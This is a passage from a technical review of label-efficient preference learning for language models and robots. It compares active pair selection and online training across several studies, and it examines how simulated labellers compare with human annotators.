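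The algorithm chooses responses but not prompts. Every prompt in the set is different and receives one label, so a batch cannot fill up with near-copies of the same question. Melo and colleagues found this problem when they selected whole batches by information gain.

### Updating the policy without collapse

The policy update uses the main head's predicted preference in place of the label itself:

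$$\Delta\theta = \left(P(A \succ B) - \tfrac{1}{2} + \varepsilon\right)\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(A) \;-\; \beta\,\nabla_\theta\, \mathrm{KL}(\bar\pi \,\|\, \pi_\theta)$$

Here π_θ(A) is the probability that the policy generates response A. The first term raises this probability if A is likely to win the comparison and lowers it if A is likely to lose. The algorithm also applies the update with A and B swapped. If the reward model gives A an 80% chance of winning, and ε is zero, A receives a weight of 0.3 and B a weight of −0.3.

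The second term penalises the policy for moving away from an anchor, π̄, and β sets the penalty's strength. The anchor's weights are a running average of the policy's recent weights, so the anchor follows the policy as it improves. The penalty therefore limits how quickly the policy changes more than how far it can eventually move from the starting policy.

Without the small positive constant ε, which Asghari and colleagues call an affirmative nudge, the win rate rose for a while and then fell sharply. This problem had held back online training. Adding ε solves it, and worked better than going back to a version saved before the fall or lowering the learning rate to delay the fall.

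ε changes each update only slightly. If ε were 0.01, the weights in the example would become 0.31 and −0.29. They would no longer cancel, so the update would slightly favour the responses the policy had just written, good or bad. One plausible reason this helps is that training can lower a response's log-probability with no natural limit, and the lost probability may go to nonsensical text. Adding ε moves some of that probability back to ordinary responses.

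The reward model also lets the policy learn from responses that nobody has labelled. For each labelled prompt, the policy trains on the labelled pair and on a pair made up of the highest- and lowest-scoring of the 16 responses. It also trains on two pairs of responses, chosen by score alone, for each of 64 additional prompts. Every pair is used in both orders, so 64 new labels support 512 policy updates, which the algorithm adds up and applies in two steps. Asghari and colleagues also tried updating the policy directly on the labels, without a reward model. This did somewhat better than offline collection but fell well short of their online method.

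### A tenfold saving with simulated labels

The full algorithm used fewer than 20,000 labels to reach a win rate that offline collection needed 200,000 to reach. Asghari and colleagues also project a thousandfold reduction in the labels needed at the million-label scale, but they get that figure by extending the fitted curves well beyond the data.

All the labels came from a simulator, a reward model built on Gemini 1.5 Pro, a much larger Google model, and trained on real human feedback. The simulator scores both responses, uses the Bradley–Terry formula to convert the scores into the probability of picking each one, and draws a choice at random with those probabilities. It also scored the finished policies. A policy's win rate is the average probability, over 1,000 new prompts, that the simulator picks its response over the starting policy's.

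The comparison favoured the offline baseline in one respect. The researchers saved the offline policy regularly during training and kept the version with the highest win rate on a separate set of 1,000 prompts, so the baseline's result was not lowered by training too long and overoptimising.

In other respects, the offline method was at a disadvantage, because its policy trained on only one random pair per prompt, in both orders, without the extra high- and low-scoring pairs or the nudge. Some of the saving may therefore come from better policy training, which a developer could perhaps add to offline collection too.

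A slight improvement in performance can also appear as a large saving in labels, as with BAL-PM's flat learning curves. Under the law that Aouad and colleagues proposed, collecting ten times as many labels, 200,000 instead of 20,000, raises the achievable reward by only about 11%, as long as the divergence budget is not the limit.

### Earlier experiments

The DeepMind group had reported a similar saving two years earlier with a simpler method. In *Efficient Exploration for LLMs*, Dwaracherla, Asghari and colleagues (2024) updated the reward model but left the policy, Gemini Nano, unchanged. For each prompt, Gemini Nano wrote 100 responses, the algorithm chose two to compare, and a simulator again supplied the label. To test the reward model, the researchers used it to pick the best of 100 responses to each new prompt.

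The most successful rule for choosing pairs of responses to label was double Thompson sampling. It picks each response by drawing a random model from an ensemble of ten and taking the response that model scores highest, so each response has some chance of being the best. Double Thompson sampling needed only about a tenth as many labels to match the performance that random pairs reached with 30,000.

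The highest-variance rule, which the 2026 algorithm uses, did well at first in these tests and then fell far behind. Dwaracherla and colleagues suggest that it kept collecting information about responses already known to be poor. This problem may matter less when the candidates are 16 responses from an improving policy, because fewer of them will be poor.

Liu, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Sample-Efficient Alignment for LLMs*, tested online updating and pair selection separately. They trained policies of 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters to summarise Reddit posts, with labels from a public reward model. They compared offline training, online training on random pairs, and online training on pairs chosen by their selection method, SEA. Online training on random pairs beat offline training at every size and with all three training losses they tried. SEA reached the same win rates as online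 training on random pairs with a fifth to a half as many labels.

SEA uses an ensemble of reward models to choose both responses. The first is the one a randomly chosen ensemble member scores highest, and the second is the response whose comparison with the first is most uncertain. This produced better final policies than choosing the most uncertain pair, so the rule in the 2026 algorithm could possibly be improved. Liu, Chen and colleagues also tried a version that kept the policy fixed, as in the earlier DeepMind experiments. That version stopped improving once the reward model had converged, because the fixed policy could not generate better responses.

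The best rule for choosing which answers to compare depends on who supplies the labels. Paid annotators can compare a good answer with a strange one if the result is informative. A chatbot's users expect two good answers, so a live service has to give up some information to keep its responses good. Double Thompson sampling gave the best responses during training, but the final policy improved more slowly than with the two rules that chose uncertain comparisons.

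Other methods add an exploration bonus to the policy's training loss to encourage more varied responses. Liu, Chen and colleagues tested one of these, XPO, which gave a small improvement for the 1-billion-parameter policy but not for the larger ones. *Data-dependent Exploration for Online Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) criticises existing bonuses for being the same across tasks and proposes one that depends on the data collected so far.

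### When random pairs do as well

In *Random Is Hard to Beat*, Oh and colleagues reached a much less favourable conclusion about selection. They used online DPO to train four language models with 1.7 to 7 billion parameters. Each run lasted 625 steps with batches of 64, so it used between 10,000 and 40,000 labels, depending on whether the four updates per label count as separate steps.

DPO implies a reward for each response:

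$$r(x, y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{start}}(y \mid x)} + \text{a constant for the prompt}$$

A response has a high implied reward if training has made the policy much more likely to write it. Oh and colleagues used a selection rule that first finds the prompts on which the policy's responses are least predictable, then takes the pairs of responses to those prompts with the largest difference in implied reward.

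They tested 27 combinations of policy, dataset and judge, with three runs of each. The judge, either a reward model or a language model, supplied the labels and also measured the win rate against the starting policy. Random selection had the higher average win rate in 17 combinations, including all six in which a GPT-5 model was the judge. The researchers also measured accuracy on standard benchmarks, to check whether training had damaged the policy's general abilities. Some of the results were:

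| Policy | Training data and judge | Win rate, random | Win rate, active | Accuracy change, random | Accuracy change, active |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | General instructions, GPT-5 | 55% | 49% | +0.1 | +0.1 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | Harmlessness, GPT-5-mini | 85% | 66% | +0.5 | +0.7 |
| Gemma-2B | Harmlessness, Beaver | 55% | 76% | −9.6 | +0.1 |
| Gemma-2B | General instructions, Skywork | 53% | 56% | −9.6 | −9.4 |
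| Llama-3.2-3B | General instructions, DeBERTa | 81% | 44% | +1.1 | −9.4 |

The accuracy changes are in percentage points. Beaver, Skywork and DeBERTa are reward models. Active selection helped most clearly for Gemma-2B on the harmlessness task. With random pairs, some runs collapsed and lost much of their accuracy, and active selection prevented this with two of the judges. In one collapsed run, the model's responses shrank from about 200 characters to nothing, while its win rate according to the judge rose above 70%.

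Oh and colleagues suggest that active selection may help stabilise fragile models, but the last two rows of the table make this less convincing. Gemma-2B lost accuracy under both methods on general instructions, and Llama-3.2-3B lost accuracy only with active selection. With three runs per combination, one or two collapses can determine the average.

Active selection took 181 seconds per cycle, and random selection took 9. The nearly three extra minutes of computing cost little compared with a batch of human labels at a dollar each, but could easily cost more than a batch of AI labels at less than a cent each.

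### ActiveDPO's contrary result

Lin, Verma and colleagues (2025), in *ActiveDPO*, also used DPO but found that active selection did help. Their rule looks for pairs that would change the policy's weights in a new direction. For each pair, it computes the gradient g of the difference in implied reward, which describes how a label on that pair would adjust the weights. It then selects the pair with the highest value of

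$$\sqrt{g^{\top} V^{-1} g}$$

The matrix V is the sum of ggᵀ over all pairs selected so far, so a pair scores low if its gradient resembles earlier ones. The score is essentially the xᵀF⁻¹x term of D-optimal design, with gradients as the features and without the p(1 − p) weighting.

A language model's full gradient has billions of entries, so the method computes the gradient only for a small set of added weights and compresses the result to 8,192 numbers. It also scales every gradient to the same magnitude, because otherwise the length of a response would affect its chance of selection.

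In each round, the policy generated three responses to each of 1,000 prompts, giving 3,000 pairs. The rule selected 50 pairs for labelling, and the policy trained on those before the next round. Lin and colleagues tested this on three models with between 2 and 7 billion parameters, using Reddit summaries and long answers to questions. Public reward models provided the labels and scored the results on 100 prompts per task. ActiveDPO generally earned higher rewards than random selection and two other rules, although the methods earned similar rewards on one task. The researchers expect smaller differences with larger models and very noisy data.

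Another experiment suggests that a label's usefulness depends on the policy being trained. Lin and colleagues fine-tuned two copies of Gemma-2B on different data, then trained both on the same three sets of preferences. One set gave the best result for one copy and the worst for the other. A selection rule that ignores the current policy would choose the same pairs for both copies.

### How far the findings conflict

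The studies differ in several ways that could explain their results:

| Study | Policy | Separate reward model | Rule for choosing pairs | Result compared with random pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dwaracherla and colleagues | Gemini Nano, fixed | Yes | Double Thompson sampling | About a tenth of the labels |
| Liu, Chen and colleagues | 1–6.9 billion parameters | Yes | A likely best response and its most uncertain rival | A half to a fifth of the labels |
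| Asghari and colleagues | 9 billion | Yes | Highest variance among 100 heads | Higher win rate |
| Lin and colleagues | 2–7 billion | No | Gradients unlike those of earlier pairs | Higher reward |
| Oh and colleagues | 1.7–7 billion | No | Unpredictable prompts, then largest difference in implied reward | No consistent gain |

The lack of a separate reward model cannot fully explain the null result, because ActiveDPO did not use one either. Model size does not explain it, because the largest policy in the table still benefited from selection, even though Oh and colleagues argue that strong pretraining leaves little for selection to add.

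The number of labels may be part of the explanation. At 50 labels per round, ActiveDPO would need 200 rounds to reach 10,000, so its results probably come from an earlier stage of training. But the advantage of the DeepMind algorithm lasted well beyond 10,000 labels, so selection does not always stop helping at that point.

The most likely explanation is the selection rule. A large difference in implied reward means that the policy already strongly favours one response, which is nearly the opposite of being uncertain. Lin and colleagues explain that such a rule might work only briefly, because many confident predictions are wrong early in training and labels correct them, but labels add little once most of those predictions are right.

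Two of the other studies also tested a rule based on this difference, with similarly poor results. Lin and colleagues found that it did worse than random selection on Llama-2-7B but well on Gemma-2B. Liu, Chen and colleagues found a clear benefit for their smallest policy and almost none for the largest. *Random Is Hard to Beat* is therefore good evidence against this rule, but it does not test disagreement between the heads of a reward model. A more direct test would run both rules and random selection in the same online set-up.

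The positive results are also limited because their labels came from models. A single reward model scores every pair by the same standards, but human annotators can disagree, which may explain why selection did not help with Zhou and Biyik's crowdworkers.

It is also unclear how much of the tenfold saving comes from selection. Asghari and colleagues credit both online learning and selection with large gains, but they show the gains as curves and do not divide the saving between the two. According to *Efficient Exploration, Reasoning, and Training-Free MTP*, in the newsletter The Weekly Salt, the curves show that periodic collection and online collection with random pairs both help but do not match the full algorithm. The periodic schedule could not have helped by 20,000 labels, because it does not introduce a new policy until after 25,600.

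If selection reduced the number of labels by a factor of two to five in the DeepMind experiment, as it did for SEA, then online collection and the changes to policy training would account for the remaining factor of two to five. This estimate is rough, and the true split could easily fall outside this range because the tasks and models were different. The evidence for online updating is more consistent than the evidence for selection. Online updating helped in every comparison that Liu, Chen and colleagues ran, while the benefit of selection depended heavily on the selection rule.

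## Building a simulated labeller

Nearly all the savings in the previous section come from experiments in which a model supplied the labels. To build a simulated labeller, a researcher must choose a ground truth for it to follow and decide what mistakes it should make. Both choices can change which method performs best.

### Why researchers simulate

*B-Pref* uses simulated labellers because they answer immediately and because researchers can score a policy trained on their feedback against the true reward. Researchers cannot do this with human labels, because they cannot directly observe the reward function behind a person's choices.

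Simulation also makes large comparisons practical. *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari* (Ibarz, Leike and colleagues, 2018) tests whether recordings of expert play reduce the number of labels an agent needs. It compares three versions of the method on nine games, with four label budgets between about 1,100 and 6,800, and runs each experiment three times. These 324 training runs used just over a million labels from an oracle. People would need more than 1,000 hours to provide that many at the 2017 speed. Human contractors provided labels for only one version of the method, at the two largest budgets.

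Experiments need repeating because reinforcement learning can give very different results when only the random seed changes. In the 2017 experiments, Christiano and colleagues ran each test with human labels only once. Progress on the hopper task was irregular because one contractor departed from the usual labelling schedule. *Accelerating the Learning of TAMER with Counterfactual Explanations* (2021) warns that studies with only a few people can give misleading results by chance. A simulated labeller applies the same standards in every run, so researchers can compare many methods under the same conditions.

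### Choosing the ground truth

In control tasks, the ground truth is usually the environment's own reward function, but researchers sometimes have to adjust it first. Christiano and colleagues removed a penalty for large joint torques from the standard robot tasks, because a person watching a video cannot see torques. They also changed tasks that ended as soon as the robot fell over, since this would have given the agent information about the goal without any label. They replaced the early ending with a penalty that the agent had to learn from the labels. In Atari games, points were sometimes so rare that both clips scored zero, and the oracle then returned a tie.

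In language tasks, a gold reward model often provides the ground truth. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, set out the design that Aouad and colleagues later followed:

1. They took a reward model with 6 billion parameters from InstructGPT, an earlier OpenAI project, and treated its scores as the true reward.
2. A policy wrote pairs of responses to the same prompts, and the gold model labelled the higher-scoring response in each pair as the better one. This produced 100,000 comparisons, of which they kept 10% for testing.
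3. They trained smaller "proxy" reward models, with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters, on these labels.
4. They optimised policies against each proxy and used the gold model to measure how the true reward changed.

Human labels would have been too expensive for this project, which needed many precise measurements to fit a curve. With the gold model, Gao and colleagues could describe overoptimisation with a formula. For best-of-N sampling, the gold reward followed

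$$R = d(\alpha - \beta d)$$

Here d is the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy, and α and β are fitted constants. The reward rises until d reaches α/(2β) and then falls. They chose this formula using results for up to 1,000 responses per prompt, then checked it on new results for up to 60,000.

Gao and colleagues labelled the response with the higher gold-model score as preferred, however small the difference. They had also tried drawing labels at random from the gold model's predicted probabilities, but the results were noisier. Under the fixed rule, a pair whose scores differ by 0.01 gets the same label as a pair whose scores differ by 3, so a proxy trained on these labels is miscalibrated. Gao and colleagues corrected this afterwards by rescaling each proxy's scores to fit the gold model's probabilities. Rescaling does not change which response has the highest score,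 so it has no effect on best-of-N sampling. By contrast, the Gemini-based simulator in the DeepMind experiments draws its labels at random from probabilities.

Proxies of every size did hardly better than chance when trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons. Going through the same labels four times instead of once did not improve the gold score, while four times as many labels helped substantially. In a set-up like this, two methods might look equally good at 1,000 labels only because neither has learned much yet. The threshold may not apply elsewhere. Gao and colleagues found that larger proxies need just as many labels to pass it, but they note that other internal results contradicted this.

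Researchers treat a gold reward model's scores as the ground truth, including the scores that are wrong. If the gold model gives high scores to long, empty answers, a policy that learns to write them will appear to have improved. Researchers can still compare how well different methods recover the gold model's preferences, even where people would disagree with those preferences.

A third option is to prompt a language model to choose the better response, as in AlpacaFarm, a simulator for research on chatbots. This needs no reward function, and the researcher can change the labeller's standards by rewriting the prompt. But the model provides choices rather than scores, so researchers usually have to measure the finished policy by its win rate, as judged by a language model.

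How well such labels can replace human ones is still disputed. According to Lambert, academic studies find that preference data from language models works about as well as human data, yet leading AI companies still treat their human data as a competitive advantage.

### Replaying human labels

Researchers can use real human judgements without hiring anyone by replaying an existing set of human labels, revealing each label only when the learner requests it. Gleave and Irving, Melo and colleagues, and Zhao and Jun tested selection rules this way. The labels already contain real human mistakes and disagreements, so neither has to be simulated.

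However, the learner can query only pairs that are already labelled, so researchers cannot use replay to test online collection. Querying the same pair again usually returns the same stored label, so the learner cannot average out a mistake. Replay also provides no ground-truth reward for the finished policy. Researchers can check how well the reward model predicts other human labels in the collection, but they need new judgements to find out whether people prefer the policy's responses.

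### *B-Pref*'s six labellers

An oracle gives every moment in a clip equal weight, notices the smallest difference and never makes a mistake. *B-Pref* turns each of these properties into a setting that researchers can change. Its program processes a pair of clips as follows:

1. If both total rewards are below a skip threshold, it discards the pair.
2. If the totals differ by less than a tie threshold, it returns a tie.
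3. Otherwise, it chooses A with probability

$$P(A \succ B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-\beta\,(S_A - S_B)}}, \qquad S = \sum_{t=1}^{H} \gamma^{H-t}\, r_t$$

4. With probability ε, it reverses the choice.

Here r_t is the reward at moment t and H is the number of moments in the clip. When β is 0, the program chooses at random, and when β is large, it almost always chooses the clip with the higher S. When the discount γ is 1, all moments count equally, and lower values give more weight to the end of the clip.

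Suppose clip A has rewards of 2, 1, 1 and 0, and clip B has rewards of 0, 0.2, 1 and 2. The totals are 4.0 and 3.2. Each labeller in the table differs from the oracle in one setting.

| Labeller | Setting | Calculation | Label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oracle | None changed | 4.0 against 3.2 | A |
| Random | β = 1 | Difference of 0.8 | A with probability 0.69 |
| Mistaken | ε = 0.1 | A is better, but 10% of labels flip | A with probability 0.90 |
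| Skipping | Skip threshold of 5 | Both totals are below 5 | None |
| Tie-giving | Tie threshold of 1 | 0.8 is less than 1 | Tie |
| Short-sighted | γ = 0.5 | 1.0 against 2.55 | B |

The short-sighted labeller multiplies the four rewards by 0.125, 0.25, 0.5 and 1 before adding them up. It picks B every time because B ends well, so repeating the question does not help.

*B-Pref* uses a milder discount of 0.9. With that discount, the scores in this example would be 3.17 and 3.06, and the labeller would still choose A. The effect is stronger on longer clips. In the locomotion tasks, where a clip has 50 moments, the last ten carry about 65% of the weight.

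Fixed thresholds would not work across tasks, because some environments give much larger rewards than others. *B-Pref* therefore sets both thresholds to a tenth of the current policy's average total reward over the length of one clip. If that average is 25, the tie-giving labeller treats any difference below 2.5 as a tie, and the skipping labeller discards a pair when both clips have total rewards below 2.5. The thresholds rise as the policy improves. *RIME* (2024), a method for filtering out wrong labels, uses the same rule for ties.

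The random labeller has no such adjustment, since β is 1 on every task. If an environment doubled all its rewards, the difference in the example would grow from 0.8 to 1.6, and the probability of choosing A would rise from 0.69 to 0.83. The same β can therefore produce a labeller that makes mistakes fairly often on one task and almost never on another. Researchers comparing tasks should probably report both β and the share of labels that disagree with the true reward.

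Cao and colleagues point out that the random labeller errs mainly when two clips are close, while the mistaken labeller is as likely to get an easy comparison wrong as a hard one. The random labeller follows the Bradley–Terry formula that the reward model assumes, so its errors carry usable information about the size of the difference between clips. No reward function can account for the mistaken labeller's errors, because their frequency doesn't depend on that difference.

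*B-Pref* changes only one setting at a time, which isolates each effect, but a real person might be short-sighted, sometimes careless and reluctant to choose between two failures in the same session. Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) combined these errors in *Deployable Human Preference Alignment in Robotics*. They created 30 simulated users, each with different weights for qualities such as stability and energy efficiency. For every label, they picked one of *B-Pref*'s five kinds of imperfection at random. At the two intensities they used, this changed 16% and 28% of the labels.

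### Wrong labels, ties and skipped pairs

*B-Pref* tests PEBBLE and an updated version of the 2017 method with each labeller on two robot locomotion tasks and two object manipulation tasks, with ten runs per condition. Both methods learned fairly efficiently from the oracle, the tie-giving labeller and the skipping labeller, but often performed poorly with the random and mistaken labellers. PEBBLE did better than the older method in most environments, and its advantage was largest on manipulation.

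On the hardest locomotion task, a walking quadruped, ties and skipped pairs led to better policies than the oracle's labels did. The benefit of ties makes sense, because the oracle picks a winner even when two clips are almost equally good, and training then pushes their scores apart when they should be close together. The benefit of skipping is harder to explain. When both clips show a robot failing to walk, the slightly higher reward of one may have little to do with walking, so the label could be misleading.

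These results suggest that a labeller can outperform the oracle. The oracle's answers are always correct, but they don't include how large the difference is. People who can declare a tie or refuse a comparison provide some of that information.

The oracle that Christiano and colleagues used in the 2017 paper made no mistakes, so their synthetic results do not show how well the method copes with wrong labels. The paper's 10% rate of random answers is an assumption in the learner's reward model, not a property of the oracle. Because a random answer is right half the time, this assumption means 5% of answers are wrong, half the rate of *B-Pref*'s mistaken labeller.

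*B-Pref* uses label smoothing to try to reduce the damage from wrong labels. This trains the reward model towards probabilities of 0.95 and 0.05 instead of 1 and 0. With 500 labels from the mistaken labeller on a walking task, label smoothing helped only marginally. *B-Pref* cites the 2017 paper for this technique, but the assumption in the 2017 paper works differently.

Suppose the reward model gives clip A a 99% chance of winning, but a wrong label favours B. The ordinary loss pushes the scores towards B with a gradient of size 0.99. Smoothing reduces the gradient only to 0.94, while the 2017 correction reduces it to 0.15 because it allows for occasional random answers. The weak result for smoothing is therefore not evidence against the 2017 correction.

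### Errors that depend on what the labeller sees

The mistaken labeller flips every label with the same probability, but people probably make more mistakes on some comparisons than on others. *An Instance-Dependent Simulation Framework for Learning with Label Noise* (2021) offers some evidence from image classification. The researchers trained ten models per dataset to act as imperfect annotators, so the chance of an error depended on the image. The models' labels were closer to real people's labels than random flips were, even flips whose rate varied by category. However, the real annotators made mistakes only about 4.8% of the time, and the researchers had to oversample these mistakes to reach the error rates of their simulated data, which weakens the comparison.

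Li, Kethireddy and Das (2026), in *Evaluating Feature Dependent Noise in Preference-based Reinforcement Learning*, applied this idea to preference labels. They started with an oracle and made its chance of error depend on the two clips. Their main types of error were:

- **Similarity errors**, which are more common when two clips look alike. In one version, the chance of a flip is one divided by the squared distance between the clips, up to a maximum of 1. A distance of 2 gives a 25% chance, and a distance of 5 gives 4%.
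- **Torque errors**, which depend on how much the forces at the robot's joints differ between the clips. The idea is that large forces make a movement look unstable and hard to judge.
- **Margin errors**, which affect the pairs whose predicted rewards are closest according to the learner's current reward model.
- **Mixed errors**, which combine margin errors with one of the other types.

They then tested whether *RIME* could filter these errors out. The filter uses KL divergence to measure the mismatch between each label and the reward model's prediction. For a label that simply picks one option, this is −ln of the probability that the reward model gave that option. The filter keeps labels with a small mismatch and can reverse those with a very large one.

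This works well when the reward model is confident and right. If it gives A a 95% chance, a correct label has a mismatch of 0.05 and a wrong one has a mismatch of 3.0, so the filter can spot the wrong one. At a 50% chance, both labels have a mismatch of 0.69 and the filter cannot distinguish them. Random flips fall partly on easy pairs, where the filter can catch them, but margin errors fall only on pairs where the two labels' mismatches differ little.

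The table shows the average return of policies trained with the filter when 30% of the labels were wrong. Higher is better.

| Type of error | Walker | Cheetah | Quadruped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random flips | 363 | 473 | 313 |
| Similarity | 517 | 381 | 214 |
| Torque | 625 | 440 | 216 |
| Margin | 498 | 182 | 195 |
| Similarity and margin | 369 | 295 | 156 |
| Torque and margin | 338 | 403 | 130 |

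Every type of error in the table did more damage than random flips on the cheetah and quadruped tasks, but most did less on the walker task. Li and colleagues suggest that errors between similar clips can be fairly harmless because such clips also tend to have similar rewards. The worst results came on the cheetah task with 40% of labels wrong. The average return was 309 with random flips, but 2 with margin errors and almost zero with the mixture of similarity and margin errors.

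Each average covers five runs, with standard deviations between 50 and 230 in the conditions shown, so many of the smaller differences could be chance. Li and colleagues compared eight types of error with random flips on the three tasks, making 24 comparisons at each error rate. These types led to lower returns than random flips in 20 comparisons at a 10% error rate, 11 at 20%, 18 at 30% and 16 at 40%. Li and colleagues also tuned the mixture of torque and margin errors separately for each task and error rate, which probably makes the mixture look more harmful relative to the other types.

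Some of these simulated labellers also make more errors than a confused person would. Someone who cannot tell two clips apart should still be right about half the time, but the margin version mislabels every pair close enough to fall below its threshold. It also bases its errors on the learner's uncertainty, which a human labeller cannot see. Its errors would match a person's only if people and the reward model found the same comparisons difficult.

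Li and colleagues also compared the filter with PEBBLE, SURF and RUNE, which do no filtering. SURF often did worst on the cheetah task, plausibly because of its pseudo-labels. RUNE, which encourages the agent to explore where its reward models disagree, tended to be the most stable.

The filter failed to come first in 94% of the conditions on the cheetah task, 63% on the walker and 56% on the quadruped. Li and colleagues present this as evidence that methods without filtering can do better in most settings. But if the four methods were equally good, each would fail to come first 75% of the time, so the filter did badly on the cheetah task and somewhat better than average on the other two.

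The same project tested prompted models as labellers. Three versions of Qwen2.5-VL, an open model that processes images and text, described two images from a task and then chose the one closer to the goal. If the model detected no difference, the researchers discarded the pair. The two tasks were balancing a pole on a cart and pushing a football into a goal with a robot arm.

On the pole task, the smallest model (7 billion parameters) got 46% of its labels wrong, and the largest (72 billion) got 0.8% wrong. On the football task, the error rates were 46% and 30%. Many of the errors involved images that looked alike, and in one example the model missed a ball that was already in the goal.

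The error rate of such labels is a poor guide to how useful they are. On the pole task, the smallest model's labels led to a return of −201, while labels flipped at random at the same rate led to −2,237. The two larger models' labels gave lower returns than random flips at matching rates, although Li and colleagues ran each of these models only once. The robot arm did not learn to score a goal from any of the three models' labels.

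## Testing a simulated labeller against people

Experiments with a simulated labeller are useful if they lead to the same conclusions as experiments with people. Matching labels are not enough to show this. In the experiments by Li and colleagues, labellers with the same error rate trained policies of very different quality. Researchers have compared simulated labellers with people in three ways:

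- Label agreement: people and the simulator label the same pairs, and the researchers count how often they choose the same option.
- Equal results: the researchers train one policy on human labels and another on simulated labels, and compare how good the two policies are.
- Same ranking: the researchers train several methods on each kind of label, and check whether the methods finish in the same order.

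A simulator can pass one of these tests and fail another. Suppose that with human labels, method A reaches a win rate of 56% and method B reaches 54%. If a simulator produces 45% and 40%, it is off by 11 and 14 points, but a researcher who relied on it would still choose the better method. If it produces 54% and 56%, it is off by only two points each, but the researcher would choose the worse method.

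Research on label efficiency aims to find out which method needs fewer labels, so the ranking of methods matters most. It also takes the most human labelling to check, because with online collection each method produces its own behaviour and people have to label every method's outputs separately.

### Human and oracle labels in 2017

For each of eight simulated robot tasks, Christiano and colleagues trained one policy on 700 human labels and others on 350, 700 and 1,400 labels from an oracle, then scored all of them with the true reward. Depending on the task, the 700 human labels worked about as well as 350 to 700 oracle labels. They also collected 5,500 human labels for each of seven Atari games. On most games, these worked as well as 5,500 oracle labels or slightly worse, and often about as well as 3,300 oracle labels.

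"Deep reinforcement learning from human preferences" suggests three reasons why human labels were less efficient than the oracle's: labelling mistakes, contractors who applied different standards within the same run, and bursts of labelling that left the labels concentrated on a narrow part of the agent's behaviour. If random flips were the only cause, the factor of 1/(1 − 2e)² would imply a flip rate of about 11% where 5,500 human labels matched 3,300 from the oracle, and about 15% where human labels were half as efficient. These rates are rough because the formula applies to close pairs and assumes Bradley–Terry noise, which an oracle's labels do not have.

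People did better than the oracle on some tasks, which mistakes cannot explain. One was Ant, a four-legged robot. The instructions told contractors to prefer clips in which the robot was standing upright, and this guidance was more useful for learning than a similar bonus in the true reward. Another was Enduro, a racing game in which an agent that explores at random rarely overtakes another car. People tended to favour any progress towards overtaking, and the resulting policy beat one that the same algorithm had trained on the actual score. But on Qbert, the policy trained on human labels never got past the first level, perhaps because short clips of that game are confusing.

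Oracle labels can therefore work better or worse than human labels. They always match the reward function, but a person who understands the goal may reward useful steps that the function leaves out. The 2017 results do not show how large either effect is, because each human result comes from a single run. One of the paper's authors also provided the labels for two of the robot tasks.

### Fifty people for every pair

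The group that developed REED later ran a more thorough comparison in *Can You Rely on Synthetic Labellers in Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning?* (Metcalf, Sarabia and colleagues, 2024). They trained a simulated two-legged robot to stand, walk and run. For each task, they compared training with crowd labels, with oracle labels, and with the true reward. Training lasted 500,000 steps, and the labels arrived in ten rounds of 100 pairs, the last at step 190,000.

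Fifty people judged each pair of clips. They could choose either clip, call a tie, or say they could not tell. The most common answer became the label, but the researchers discarded the pair if that answer was "cannot tell". In total, 2,033 people in 46 countries gave about 280,000 judgements.

A vote among 50 people removes most accidental mistakes, so the remaining differences from the oracle should mainly reflect how people in general saw the clips. The vote also makes these labels far more reliable than the single judgements most projects can afford.

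Each score in the table is the policy's return divided by the return of a policy trained on the true reward for the same number of steps. In each pair, the first score is for the crowd's labels and the second is for the oracle's.

| Task | First-round labels that matched | Score after the first round | Average up to the last round | Average after the last round |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standing | 71% | 0.66 / 0.54 | 0.59 / 0.60 | 0.61 / 0.96 |
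| Walking | 75% | 0.87 / 0.69 | 0.56 / 0.54 | 0.80 / 0.91 |
| Running | 58% | 1.01 / 0.96 | 0.40 / 0.42 | 0.53 / 0.60 |

In the first round, people and the oracle labelled the same clips for all three tasks, because the robot had only explored until then. The labels matched least often for running, where the two policies were almost equally good, and most often for walking, where the policies differed most, but three tasks are too few to establish a pattern. The scores for running may also be close to 1 because the robot learns little about running in 20,000 steps, even with the true reward.

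The agreement rates look lower than they would if people had been forced to choose. The oracle never called a tie in this round, so every tie from the crowd counted as a mismatch. Metcalf and colleagues think these ties explain why people did better at first. This explanation fits the *B-Pref* result for the labeller that gives ties.

### Why the oracle pulled ahead

After the last round, the oracle's policies were better than the crowd's on all three tasks. The gap was largest for standing, where the oracle's policy improved to 0.96 and the crowd's stayed at about 0.6. Metcalf and colleagues conclude that people can no longer guide the policy well once the clips resemble the target behaviour.

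However, the annotators agreed with one another more as training went on. Their Fleiss' kappa, a version of Cohen's kappa for more than two raters, rose from about 0.1 in the first round to 0.45 in the last. People evidently saw clearer differences between the later clips, though these may not have been the differences the reward function measures. In the simulator's formula, which Cao and colleagues reproduce, torso height accounts for three quarters of the standing component. A slight crouch would therefore lower the score, even though people might well accept it as standing.

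The gap opened after labelling had stopped, while both policies trained for another 310,000 steps on reward models that no longer changed. Another possible explanation is therefore that the crowd's reward model had errors that only mattered for new kinds of behaviour, and there were no new labels to correct them. The experiment cannot distinguish this from a decline in the quality of the last labels. Collecting labels until the end of training would help to distinguish the two.

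The scoring also favours the oracle, because the same reward function produced its labels and measured the finished policies, and people did not judge the results. In one example, the robot that the crowd had taught to walk was running, with both feet off the ground at once. The reward function for walking does not penalise this, since it gives full marks for any speed above the target. A score of 0.80 therefore measures how well the policy did on the reward function, which may differ from how well it satisfied the people who trained it.

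### Keeping only the labels people agree on

Developers often clean their data by removing labels that annotators disagree on. Metcalf and colleagues tested this practice using the first round. For each task, they trained one policy on the 100 pairs with the highest agreement, one on the 100 with the lowest and one on 100 random pairs.

| Task | Highest agreement | Random | Lowest agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
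| Standing | 0.55 | 0.66 | 0.44 |
| Walking | 0.56 | 0.87 | 0.49 |
| Running | 1.08 | 1.01 | 0.87 |

Random pairs gave better results than the highest-agreement pairs for standing and walking, and the small difference for running was within the variation between runs. The lowest-agreement pairs did worst on all three tasks. Only 173 pairs were usable, so the highest- and lowest-agreement sets shared 27 pairs, which probably reduced the difference between their results.

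Selecting for agreement probably did not help because it removes the close pairs, which carry the most information about the size of a difference.

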